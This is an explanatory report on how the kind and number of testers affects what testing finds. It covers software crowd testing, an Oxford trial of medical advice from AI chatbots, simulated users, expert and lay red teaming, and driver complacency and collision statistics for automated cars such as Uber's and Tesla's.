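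Extra people can make up for some missing expertise. *More Testers* (Mäntylä and Itkonen, 2012) cites a study by Fölstad in which one usability expert found 40% of the problems on average, and one person who knew the work the software was for found 25%. Groups of five found 68% and 55% respectively. Across 13 sets of results from testing, reviewing and usability inspection, Mäntylä and Itkonen calculate that adding a second person raised the share of defects found by 25% to 78%, and by about half on average.

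For their own experiment, the researchers planted 24 defects in one part of the text editor jEdit, which also had real defects. In one year, 79 students on a software testing course in Helsinki had two hours to test it. The next year, 51 students could take as long as they liked, and took 9.87 hours on average. The students worked alone, and the researchers later combined their results in thousands of random orders to see what crowds of different sizes would have found.

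| Testers | Total hours | Different defects found | Defects per hour | Duplicate reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unhurried | 9.9 | 11.3 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 1 hurried | 2 | 7.6 | 3.8 | 0 |
| 2 hurried | 4 | 12.1 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 5 hurried | 10 | 19.3 | 1.9 | 19 |
| 10 hurried | 20 | 25.8 | 1.3 | 50 |
| 40 hurried | 80 | 40.9 | 0.5 | 262 |

Five hurried testers, working two hours each, found 71% more defects than one unhurried tester did in about ten hours. The total keeps rising as more people join, since each may notice a defect that everyone else missed. But testers find fewer new defects per hour as the group grows, because the easy ones have already been found and a newcomer spends most of the two hours finding them again. The tenth hurried tester adds about one new defect, and the forty-first adds 0.3.

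The repeats are *duplicate reports*, which describe a defect that somebody else has already reported. There are also *invalid reports*, which describe something that isn't a defect or are too muddled to understand. About 18% of hurried testers' reports and 27% of unhurried testers' reports were invalid. Someone has to read both kinds. Going from ten hurried testers to forty adds 15 defects and about 212 duplicates. At ten minutes each, the duplicates alone would take about 35 hours to read, in addition to 60 more hours of testing.

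To find the best size of crowd, Mäntylä and Itkonen combined the share of all known defects that a crowd found (E) with the share of its findings that were valid (V), using the harmonic mean:

F = 2 × E × V ÷ (E + V)

The score is high only if both shares are high. For hurried testers, it peaks at 17 people if duplicates take no effort to handle, but at five if a duplicate is as bad as an invalid report. A company with good software for matching reports can therefore use a much larger crowd. Duplicates also have some value, because they confirm that a defect is real and may show how many people are likely to encounter it.

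The experiment is weaker evidence about time pressure than about the number of testers. The two groups came from different years, and the hurried students worked in a supervised classroom while the others worked on their own and reported their own hours. Comparing five hurried testers with one unhurried tester also changes both the number of people and the time pressure. Most of the five testers' advantage probably came from having different people, because five unhurried testers found only 32% more defects than five hurried ones despite working nearly five times as many hours.

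### The Oxford medical trial

Participants in the software experiments were looking for faults. Most people who use an AI chatbot just want an answer, and failures may come from miscommunication between the user and the chatbot. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial at the University of Oxford that tested for this with 1,298 people, selected to match the make-up of the UK adult population.

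Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, and participants had to work out what might be wrong in each and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. VentureBeat's *Just add humans* describes one in which a 20-year-old engineering student gets a crippling headache on a night out. It hurts him to look down, which is an important clue. His regular drinking, the flat he shares with six friends and the exams he has just finished are red herrings. He has a subarachnoid haemorrhage, or bleeding around the brain, and should go to an emergency department immediately.

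The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models, with no person involved. Finally, they had a language model play the patient and told it to describe the symptoms in lay terms, keep its messages short and use no medical knowledge.

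Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* gives the figures for naming at least one relevant condition, both for the models alone and for the people using them. VentureBeat adds the other two figures from the 2025 preprint.

| Who worked through the scenario | Named a relevant condition | Missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 5.1% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 39.3% |
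| People using the models | at most 34.5% | at least 65.5% |
| People using their usual resources | 47.0% | 53.0% |

A developer who tested only the models would have expected people using them to miss the condition one time in twenty. People using the models missed it about two times in three, and did worse than people using a search engine. The simulated patients predicted people's results better, but their score was only a little over halfway from the models' score to the people's.

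The models were much worse at choosing what to do than at naming the condition. Alone, they picked a correct course of action in 56.3% of cases. People using them did so in at most 44.2%, which was no better than the control group. The drop was 12 percentage points, compared with 60 for naming the condition, so testing the models alone was much more misleading about naming a patient's condition than about choosing what to do for the same patient.

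Some of the problems arose because participants left out details. One participant with the gallstones scenario mentioned severe stomach pains and vomiting after a takeaway, but not where the pain was or how often it came. Command R+ suggested indigestion, and the participant gave that as the answer. According to Adam Mahdi, who ran the study, people tend to give information gradually rather than all at once.

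Small differences in wording could also change a chatbot's advice. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that two participants described the same brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o, both mentioning a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One said they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly recommended urgent care. The other mentioned a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a possible migraine and rest in a dark room.

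Participants also ignored good answers. GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, but no more than 34.5% of participants' final answers included one. Compared with the models' 94.9%, these figures suggest that roughly half the loss occurred before the model named the condition and half afterwards, though the split is inexact because the 94.9% is an average over three models. A tester who checked only the model's replies would have missed the loss that occurred afterwards.

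Ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, did not predict these results. The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* notes that the models did well on MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exam questions, but that this did not carry over to conversations with people. An exam question already contains the facts a doctor would need, so it can't test whether a patient would think to mention them.

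The percentages are for models from late 2024 and may be quite different for current ones. Mahdi argues that better medical knowledge would have helped little, since the models already had most of it. A newer model that asks more questions might help a lot.

In another randomised trial, *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, people judged how urgently a case needed care before and after getting advice from either Ada, a symptom-checking app, or ChatGPT. Their accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada but stayed flat with ChatGPT, at 54.8% before and 54.2% after. Most of the difference came from mild cases. The share of self-care cases that people recognised as such rose from 13.1% to 36.9% with Ada and fell from 16.3% to 8.1% with ChatGPT. The harm in this trial was therefore mostly needless visits to the doctor, rather than missed emergencies such as a brain haemorrhage.

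These participants also tended to stick with their first answer. When they had started out wrong and Ada gave correct advice, they switched to the right answer only 37% of the time. This tendency also protected them from bad advice, since 72% kept their answer when they had started out right and Ada was wrong. It may help explain why a model's own accuracy is a poor predictor of what its users will do. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025), a review of 19 studies, put language models' accuracy on this kind of decision at 57.8% to 76.0% and lay people's at 47.3% to 62.4%. The models did not help participants in the ChatGPT trial, although these ranges suggest there was room for them to do so.

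### Simulated users

Recruiting 1,298 people is expensive, so developers want to know whether simulated users could replace real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks for an AI agent, a model that carries out jobs on the user's behalf. The simulated users were more alike and more cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start, objected less when something went wrong, and often rated the agent more favourably.

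The failures also differ. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the agent was to blame for 48.9% of failed tasks with simulated users, whereas with people the human user was the main source of failure 62.2% of the time. The agent also sometimes chose the right action but got the details wrong (refunding the wrong order, for example). It made this kind of error in 32.2% of cases with simulated users. With people, the rate ranged from 23.2% to 45.8% depending on the group, and was highest for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A developer who relied on the simulation would have seen a middling error rate and missed that one group of customers was getting much worse service.

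*SIM-UT* (2026) tested medical chatbots for Kenya, South Africa and India on simulated patients based on real conversations. It concluded that this testing reduces the number of failures that reach real users but does not eliminate them, and that somebody still has to monitor the chatbots after release. Simulated users seem most useful as a cheap extra round of testing before any people take part.

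### Experts and lay people as judges of harm

Few researchers have directly compared experts with lay people as red teamers of AI models. A pilot by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) comes closest. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports that five organisations submitted seven AI applications for three scenarios, including a meal planner. Red teamers tried to make the applications break set rules, and field testers used them under conditions that NIST says "mimic the real world". NIST (2025) combined the testers' own impressions with the judgements of expert annotators. But the red teamers and field testers had different instructions, which could explain differences in their findings as easily as skill could.

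Singapore ran a larger exercise on bias. IMDA's *Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) began with 54 experts in fields such as culture and language from nine Asian countries, who looked for harmful stereotypes about social groups in their own countries. They tested four models and, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, produced over 1,000 successful prompts, an average of at least 18 per expert. The public joined a month later, bringing the total to over 350 people. Even a full count for each group would be hard to interpret, because the experts worked together at an event and the public worked online for up to 12 days. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), which reviews both the American and Singaporean exercises, argues that public red teaming can deliver meaningful results, but not that the public finds as much as experts do.

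Comparisons may be scarce partly because specialists from other fields seldom take part in red teaming. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with 22 people who red-team language models. None had worked with an expert from outside computer science specifically on red teaming, although one said that classifying harm often requires such expertise.

Some evidence suggests that lay people are unreliable judges of harmful output. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports harm ratings 100 points apart for dangerous requests that differed only in wording. The paper argues that raters reacted to the wording because they lacked the knowledge to assess the danger. That is plausible, but experts did not rate the same requests, so we don't know how much better they would do.

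In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated three models' answers to 30 medical questions from an online forum. The physicians scored accuracy and potential harm, while the lay people scored ease of understanding and trustworthiness. These ratings can show whether lay people trust answers that physicians consider dangerous, but not whether they could recognise the danger if asked to look for it.

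Experts also disagree with each other. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), two expert raters assessed 12 conversations from the Oxford trial. When a model failed to respond, one attributed it to a technical fault and the other considered it "hostile".

### Limits of a controlled comparison

These experiments are good at measuring *relative yield*, or how much more one group finds than another in the same product. Every group faces the same faults, whereas a motorway commuter has an easier set than a test driver in Amsterdam. The ratio may not apply to other products. In Nielsen's test of a telephone banking system, a double specialist found nearly three times as many problems as a student, but that specialist might have no advantage with a text editor.

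These experiments are too small to detect most rare failures. Mäntylä and Itkonen's 130 students spent a total of about 660 hours on the part of jEdit that both groups tested. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 hours would have had only about a 6% chance of appearing in that time. By the rule of three, a failure that never occurred in the Oxford trial's 1,800 conversations with the models could still affect up to 1 conversation in 600. ChatGPT answers more than 40 million healthcare questions a day, according to Science News, so a failure at that rate could occur about 67,000 times a day.

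The Oxford participants were also acting out an illness from a script. Someone with a real haemorrhage might describe it worse because they are in pain, or better because they know exactly where it hurts. A wrong answer had no consequences for the participants, so they may have been quicker to accept the first plausible one.

The experiments were also short. Hewlett-Packard's six users had about five hours with the program, and the Helsinki students who worked without time pressure took about ten. That is enough time to find a menu annoying, but hardly enough to come to rely on a product and stop checking what it does.

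## How test drivers and car owners watch an automated car

A driver who stops watching an automated car can make a road test much more dangerous, because the driver is often the last protection against a software error.

### The supervisor's task

The supervisor of an automated car has to keep watching the road, notice the car's mistakes, and take over in time to prevent harm. The car often gives no warning, because software that has failed to recognise a pedestrian can't alert anyone to the danger.

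Drivers can be slow to take over from an automated car. Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) mentions a Virginia Tech study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely, and a NHTSA study in which some took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert. At 65 mph, a car travels about 480 feet in five seconds and 1,600 feet in 17.

The danger may also keep growing after the driver takes over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, compiled 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of Level 2 cars on real roads. In 2,031 of the cases they examined, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. They measured the danger by *time to collision*, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, so a car 30 metres behind another and gaining 10 metres per second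 has a time to collision of three seconds. In 78.5% of these cases, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off, so a driver who waits until the last second to take over may be too late.

Noticing the mistake is probably the hardest part of the job, and it gets harder as the software improves. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reviews the research in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). People monitor automated systems poorly and are worse at detecting failures when a system rarely fails. Researchers call this *automation complacency* and have found it in air traffic control,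 aviation and shipping as well as in cars.

Complacency can cancel out an improvement in the software. If e is the number of dangerous errors per mile and m is the chance that the supervisor misses one, then

uncaught errors per mile = e × m

If a car makes one dangerous error every 100 miles and the driver misses 1 in 100 of them, one error gets through every 10,000 miles. If a new version makes only one error every 1,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and misses 1 in 10, one still gets through every 10,000 miles. The new version is twice as dangerous as the old if the driver misses 1 in 5, and twice as safe if the driver misses 1 in 20. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows precisely how often real drivers miss errors, so the common claim that better automation is more dangerous may or may not be true of a particular car.

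Guy Mangiamele, who directs the car-evaluation firm AMCI Testing, suggests in Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* (2026) that Tesla's system may go 500 or 1,000 miles before it gets something wrong. At an average of 30 mph, a driver would have to watch it for up to 33 hours to see one mistake.

Knowing about the handoff problem does not necessarily protect a driver from it. Raffi Krikorian used to run Uber's self-driving division, where his team taught test drivers when and how to intervene. *The Handoff Problem (Updated)* (2026) quotes his account of crashing his own Tesla into a wall after three years of using its automated driving system. The steering wheel jerked during a turn, the car slowed unexpectedly, and he turned the wheel to take over. He doesn't know exactly what the system was doing, so it is unclear how much the software or his late steering was to blame.

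### Owners over weeks and months

Most observations of owners come from simpler systems than FSD. These systems keep a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the one ahead. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021) examines 290 occasions on which drivers switched off Autopilot on the highway when nothing critical was happening. It reports that drivers looked away from the road for longer at a time with Autopilot on, and checked places relevant to driving, such as the mirrors, less often. Most of their off-road glances went down or to the centre of the dashboard for reasons unrelated to driving, and 22% of those lasted over two seconds.

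CleanTechnica (2021) objected to headlines claiming that the study showed every Tesla owner was inattentive. The objection is fair, since a long glance doesn't necessarily lead to a crash, and a driver can safely take more of them on an empty highway. But drivers relaxed quickly. In *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, a study of 16 Tesla owners, the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32% immediately after they switched Autopilot on.

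The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has followed drivers for longer. It lent people a Volvo with a system called Pilot Assist. According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, the drivers were at first no more inattentive with the system than without it. After a month, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of inattention while using it as at the start. By then they were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel with the system on as when driving manually.

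In a follow-up, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Cicchino, Teoh and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis with three new groups of nine or ten people and got a less clear result. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that one group was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout the month, with no real change between the first two weeks and the last two. Some drivers may therefore become complacent immediately. The groups were small and used different software versions, but all three were more distracted with the system on.

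Cars can also monitor their drivers, and drivers adapt to that too. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, followed 14 people through a month with a Tesla Model 3. None had used partial automation before, and each had 30 minutes of instruction in the parked car and an hour of training on the road. Autopilot measured their attention only by whether they applied force to the steering wheel. If they didn't, it flashed a light, then added tones, and finally slowed the car and locked them out of Autopilot for the rest of the drive.

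The 14 drivers triggered 3,858 reminders on 1,233 trips, and 16 lockouts. Over the month they responded to reminders faster, so fewer reminders escalated. But they also looked away more, did more things unrelated to driving and triggered more first warnings. They had learned how long they could ignore the road before the reminders escalated. More encouragingly, Mueller and colleagues also conclude that drivers change their behaviour in response to safeguards, so better safeguards might produce better habits.

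Some owners do not see themselves as supervisors. In IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), 53% of regular users of General Motors' Super Cruise, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of users of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist said they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024) gives the sample sizes as about 200 for each brand, so the gap between Nissan and the others is much too large to be chance. It may come from how the systems work, how the companies advertise them, or who buys the cars.

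The technology in these studies is now outdated, but newer evidence points the same way. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) reports that drivers directed 41.2% of their gaze at the road during automated driving and 75.4% during manual driving. The car alerted these drivers when they needed to take over, so they had better reason to look away than a Tesla owner has.

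An owner can also be wrong about whether the system is on. Kyle Shanahan, the head coach of the San Francisco 49ers, had used FSD for years. In 2026, he bent down to pick up his phone, thinking the system was on. It was off, and according to Carscoops the car veered into oncoming traffic, leaving him with broken bones and a concussion. Testing the software alone would never have revealed this kind of mistake.

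### Google's commuters

Google learned about driver complacency from its own employees. In autumn 2012 it lent self-driving Lexus cars to volunteers from outside the development team for the freeway part of their commute. The project later became Waymo, which says the volunteers signed a promise to pay attention all the time and knew they would be on camera. According to Crider (2020), there were dozens of volunteers, and the company threatened to take the car away from anyone who broke the rules.

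The volunteers loved the cars and soon stopped watching the road. One turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop to charge his phone. Another fell asleep at around 55 mph, after which Google shut the project down, according to Business Insider. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech* that the company decided in 2013 to remove the human from the driving task completely. It did so partly because of the trial and partly because Google wanted to build cars for people who cannot drive.

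Waymo's account gives examples but no rates, so it can't show how common the worst behaviour was. The trial was still valuable because ordinary commuters revealed a fault in the idea of supervised highway driving. Professional test drivers, with a job to lose and a procedure to follow, might have taken much longer to reveal it. Google learned this without a reported injury, but the trial also exposed other people on the freeway to risk.

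### The Uber crash in Tempe

Professional supervision failed on 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The operator had completed a three-week training programme, driven the same test route 73 times in autonomous mode, and received a reward from Uber for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

That night her phone streamed a television show for the whole trip. NTSB investigators found from the cabin video that she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards the phone, once for 26.5 seconds, in which a car at 45 mph covers a third of a mile.

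The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept changing how it classified her and never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed the software to hold back hard braking for one second after detecting an emergency, partly to avoid false alarms and partly to let the operator take over. The operator looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and react, and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

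The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's distraction, and that Uber's poor oversight contributed. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two operators to one, which left one person to watch the road and make notes on a tablet. General Motors' Cruise kept two people in its cars, according to Fortune (2019).

Uber had cameras in the cabins, but supervisors rarely looked at the video. In the few checks they made between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules. Uber retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. The investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash.

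Repetition may have made the job harder, since watching the same route for the 73rd time must be very dull. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. A fixed route gives engineers comparable data.

### What a safety driver programme adds

SAE J3018 provides guidance on road-testing prototype automated vehicles. A safety driver programme sets rules for choosing, training and monitoring drivers, limiting their hours, and reviewing incidents. Uber had written rules for most of these, and the NTSB report describes how they worked in practice before the crash and what Uber changed before it resumed testing in December 2018.

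| Element | Uber before the crash | Later change or lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Age 21 or over, one to three years' driving experience, no major violation in three years | The operator's licence and experience played no part in the crash |
| Training | Three weeks, including a closed course with motorised dummy pedestrians | More on distraction, emergency manoeuvres and communication between operators |
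| Shift limits | At most 10 hours' driving, with a break after 4.5 hours or less | Fatigue played no part; the operator had been driving for about 45 minutes |
| Monitoring | Cabin video, with infrequent checks | An immediate alert, and a report to a supervisor, when the operator looks away for several seconds |
| Second person | None since late 2017 | Two operators again, so the driver only has to watch the road and take over |
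| Incident review | Operators' notes on unusual events; discipline for breaking the rules | Internal and external reviews of the company's safety procedures |

Companies can review test drives to assess the car as well as to discipline drivers. Google (2016) described how its engineers used a simulator to replay every takeover by a test driver and predict what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened. They could then separate the takeovers that prevented a crash from those that were merely cautious.

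No published study appears to measure how many crashes such a programme prevents. The effect cannot be isolated in Uber's record after 2018, because the company added the second operator, the new cameras and the extra training at about the same time as it reactivated Volvo's automatic emergency braking. The NTSB judged that the second operator and live monitoring had begun to fix the oversight problem, but this was expert opinion rather than a measurement.

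Indirect evidence suggests that continuous monitoring keeps drivers attentive better than training does. Uber's operator had practised with dummy pedestrians and still watched television at the wheel, whereas drivers in the Model 3 study responded to a monitoring system that reacted within seconds. A developer can also monitor a few hundred employees, and dismiss inattentive ones, far more easily than it can police a million customers.

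### The dispute of 2021

In 2021 Tesla was letting a growing number of owners test Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta on city streets. In Electrek's *NTSB says Tesla’s Full Self-Driving beta is ‘misleading & irresponsible’*, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy argued that Tesla should deal with basic safety issues before expanding FSD to more streets. She thought the name "Full Self-Driving" had misled many people into misusing the technology.

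Consumer Reports contrasted Tesla with Argo AI, Cruise and Waymo, which told the magazine they tested on private tracks or with trained safety drivers. In the same article, MIT researcher Bryan Reimer pointed out that a Tesla owner might know something about the risk, but bystanders did not know that a test vehicle was near them.

William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer, argued in JURIST's *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* that Tesla owners were testing a Level 4 car. They reasoned that a Level 4 prototype stays at Level 4 even while a human supervises it, and that Tesla described its system as designed for trips with no action by the person in the driver's seat. But California's rules at the time did not count members of the public driving their own cars as test drivers, so Widen and Koopman concluded that Tesla was deploying an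 autonomous vehicle without a permit.

Tesla told California regulators that the system was at Level 2. In Tesla's defense, CleanTechnica's *Hey, NTSB, Where’s The Evidence Tesla’s FSD Beta Is Dangerous?* noted that the company had started with no more than 1,000 people with good driving records, watched them with the cabin camera and removed some who didn't pay attention. The article reported no known crashes among them. It also noted that Uber's trained operator had killed someone, and argued that no amount of training stops people from doing something stupid.

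The clean record was weak evidence even at the time. Suppose 1,000 testers had each driven 1,000 miles, a million in all, without a crash. By the rule of three, their true rate could still have been as high as 300 crashes per 100 million miles, compared with about 190 for American drivers. The record would also have missed any crash that went unreported.

NHTSA has demanded information from Tesla about cases in which any version of FSD may have broken traffic laws in responding to signals, signs or lane markings. In October 2026, Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* that a Tesla had killed a man while its driver assistance was on. One death is not enough to calculate a crash rate, but it shows that the danger is more than hypothetical.

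Tesla's reading of the law has held up better, since California still treats these owners as ordinary drivers. But legal responsibility doesn't ensure that owners watch the road. In a survey reported in Reuters' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety, survey finds* (2026), transport specialists ranked misuse of driver assistance and distraction by in-car features as bigger risks than mechanical faults.

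The claim that Tesla monitored its testers has some merit, because the cabin camera was a stricter check than the steering-wheel sensor in the Model 3 study. The critics were right that owners lacked a professional's training and supervision, though the Uber crash shows that they may have expected too much of training. Reimer's point about consent doesn't depend on the crash record, because pedestrians haven't agreed to be part of a test by either a professional or a customer. The professional's only advantage is that he or she exposes them to less danger.

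### What a takeover records

Engineers often judge an automated car by its *disengagements*, the moments when the driver takes over or the system hands back control. According to Consumer Watchdog's *Google Car's Computer Got Smarter In 2015*, Google's first disengagement report to California showed that its cars handed over control seven times less often in the last quarter of 2015 than in a similar period of 2014. Better software is a likely explanation, but easier roads or more trusting test drivers would also lower the figure.

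Many takeovers have nothing to do with a fault. Wang and Zhou kept only 6,206 of their 16,446 takeovers (38%) for analysis, after removing turns, lane changes, stops at red lights and cases with an unclear context. Even in the rest, the driver may only have disliked what the car was doing. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and colleagues, 2023) examines this. Drawing on Nordhoff's research, Wang and Zhou say that drivers may take over when the car stops responding in the way they consider appropriate, which a nervous driver will judge differently from a patient one.

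The car's design also affects what counts as a disengagement. According to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, Ford's BlueCruise stays on when the driver adjusts the steering within the lane, whereas Tesla's Autopilot stops its lane-centring. The same steering adjustment would therefore count as a disengagement only in the Tesla. Disengagements are also an imprecise marker of when the driver takes over. Wang and Zhou found that in 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the system switched off.

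Trained and untrained drivers can record the same number of disengagements for different reasons. Suppose a car makes one dangerous error and ten clumsy but harmless moves over 1,000 miles. A safety driver with orders to take over when in doubt does so all 11 times. An owner takes over for the dangerous error and two of the clumsy moves, but also switches the system off eight times to park or stop for petrol, so the owner's log also shows 11 disengagements. An engineer who wanted to fix the software would find 11 useful examples in the safety driver's log but only three in the owner's.

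Now suppose the owner is looking at a phone during the dangerous error, and nothing happens. The log shows 10 disengagements instead of 11, so the car looks slightly safer because the owner wasn't watching. A falling disengagement rate is therefore hard to trust unless somebody has also checked that the drivers were paying attention.

Owners also choose where to use the system. An owner who always drives manually through a confusing junction will never record a disengagement there.

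A planned test can record mistakes that don't lead to a takeover. *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (Landymore, 2026) reports the results of a test of FSD in 30 km/h zones by the Belgian road-safety group Johanna.be. The car averaged 44 km/h in 55% of the zones and displayed the wrong limit in 90% of them. On streets where Belgian law forbids overtaking cyclists, the car made several attempts to overtake that the driver had to abort. An owner would probably have intervened too, at least when a cyclist was in obvious danger. But an owner who was late for work might have let the car do 44 km/h in a 30 km/h zone, and the disengagement log would not have recorded the speeding.

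## Collision counts from owners' cars and engineers' cars

An airbag goes off whether or not the driver was watching the road, so collision counts depend less on the driver's judgement than disengagement counts do. Collisions are also much rarer than disengagements. Tesla's dashboard for European regulators gives collision counts for owners in North America and for trained drivers in Europe, whom the company calls engineering operators.

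Tesla counts a *major collision* when an airbag or another single-use restraint deploys. A *minor collision* changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds without setting off any such restraint. The owners' figures cover January to October 2025.

| With FSD (Supervised) on | Owners, North America | Trained drivers, Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Miles | 1,912 million | 993,940 |
| Major collisions | 382 | 0 |
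| Minor collisions | 1,153 | 0 |
| Major collisions per million miles | 0.20 | 0 |
| 95% upper bound on that rate | 0.22 | 3.0 |

The owners' cars had a major collision about once every five million miles. At that rate, someone who drove 12,000 miles a year would have one roughly every 400 years.

### A clean million miles

Tesla gives inconsistent figures for how far its trained drivers drove. It reports 993,940 miles in one place and 793,000 in its summary of the same study, while its table of European mileage for 2025 adds up to 755,922. Tesla does not explain the difference, but it may have updated only some of the figures or counted different months.

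Even the longest of these distances is short for measuring collision rates. By the rule of three, having no major collisions in 993,940 miles is compatible with a rate of up to 3 per million miles, about 15 times the owners' rate. For 793,000 miles, the limit is 3.8 per million, or 19 times the owners' rate. If the trained drivers crashed as often as the owners, they would still have an 82% chance of covering 993,940 miles without a major collision, and a 45% chance of covering that distance without a collision of any kind.

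The American owners may also be the wrong comparison, because European roads are safer. Europeans driving modern Teslas by hand had 0.28 major collisions per million miles in 2025, compared with 0.51 for North Americans. Those Europeans would have a 75% chance of driving 993,940 miles without a major collision, and a 31% chance of avoiding minor ones as well. The trained drivers' record therefore can't show that the system is safer than a European driving without it.

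Tesla's trained drivers also drove 1,953,566 miles by hand in Europe to record good driving for the software to learn from. Tesla lists no collisions for those miles either. Ordinary European owners driving by hand would have about a 10% chance of covering that distance without a collision of either kind, and about a 3% chance of covering the manual and FSD distances combined without one. The trained drivers are probably more careful than the average owner, which may partly explain why Tesla lists no collisions with FSD on.

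Another possible reason is that Tesla counts the two groups' collisions differently. For the trained drivers, it claims no collisions "due to FSD (Supervised) performance". Those drivers could still have had collisions that somebody else caused, such as a van running into the back of a test car at a red light. For the owners, Tesla counts every collision in which FSD was on at any point in the last five seconds before impact, whoever was to blame.

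### What the trained drivers did find

Automatic emergency braking, in which the car brakes by itself because a crash looks imminent, happens far more often than crashes do, so a million miles of driving gives some evidence about how often it occurs. On motorways, main roads and busy town streets, the trained drivers' cars braked this way 70% to 97% less often per mile than European owners' cars driven by hand.

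On local access roads, the small streets people use only to reach an address, the trained drivers' cars did no better with FSD than European owners did driving by hand. The trained drivers' cars made 683 emergency stops per million miles, compared with 654 for the European owners. North American owners using FSD had 56, about a twelfth of the trained drivers' rate.

European streets explain part of this gap, since hand-driven Teslas brake this way about twice as often on local roads in Europe as in North America. The trained drivers' instructions may explain some of the rest. Tesla trains them to use the system with as little human input as possible, so they may let the car continue where an owner would have taken over or driven by hand from the start. The trained drivers' figure comes from only 37 events, many of them close together in time, so the true ratio could be quite different. Tesla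 also points to the low mileage and to software version changes during the tests.

Trained drivers revealed much more on the fixed routes in six cities, where having to take over at a junction, crossing or sign counted as a failure. Tesla says it had not trained the software on any of these routes.

| Encounter | Times tested | Failures | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | 73,230 | 572 | 99.2% |
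| Pedestrian crossing | 47,474 | 161 | 99.7% |
| Traffic light | 34,024 | 846 | 97.5% |
| Roundabout | 6,974 | 74 | 98.9% |
| Stop sign | 2,707 | 191 | 92.9% |
| Keeping out of a bus lane | 1,329 | 95 | 92.9% |
| Giving way to a tram | 1,181 | 0 | 100% |
| Motorway exit | 861 | 51 | 94.1% |

Across all 24 types of encounter, the car failed in 2,267 of 233,021 encounters, or about once every 10 km. An owner who met one such stop sign every working day would have to intervene about 15 times a year. Hardly any of these failures would appear in a collision count. When a car strays into a bus lane, for example, the usual result is a fine rather than a crash.

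The failures were also concentrated in certain places. Tesla's daytime results come in six groups, apparently one for each city. In one group the car failed 58 of 291 bus-lane tests, more than half of the bus-lane failures in the study. In another it failed 26 of 113 motorway exits, while in the other five groups it failed none. An engineer can go there and find out what causes the failures, but the published data on the owners' 382 major collisions provide no similar starting point.

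Tesla reports no safety-critical events in the fixed-route study, which covered 22,900 km and 233,021 encounters. Counting encounters instead of distance does not strengthen this result, because both figures describe the same drives. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as one event every 7,600 km on these routes.

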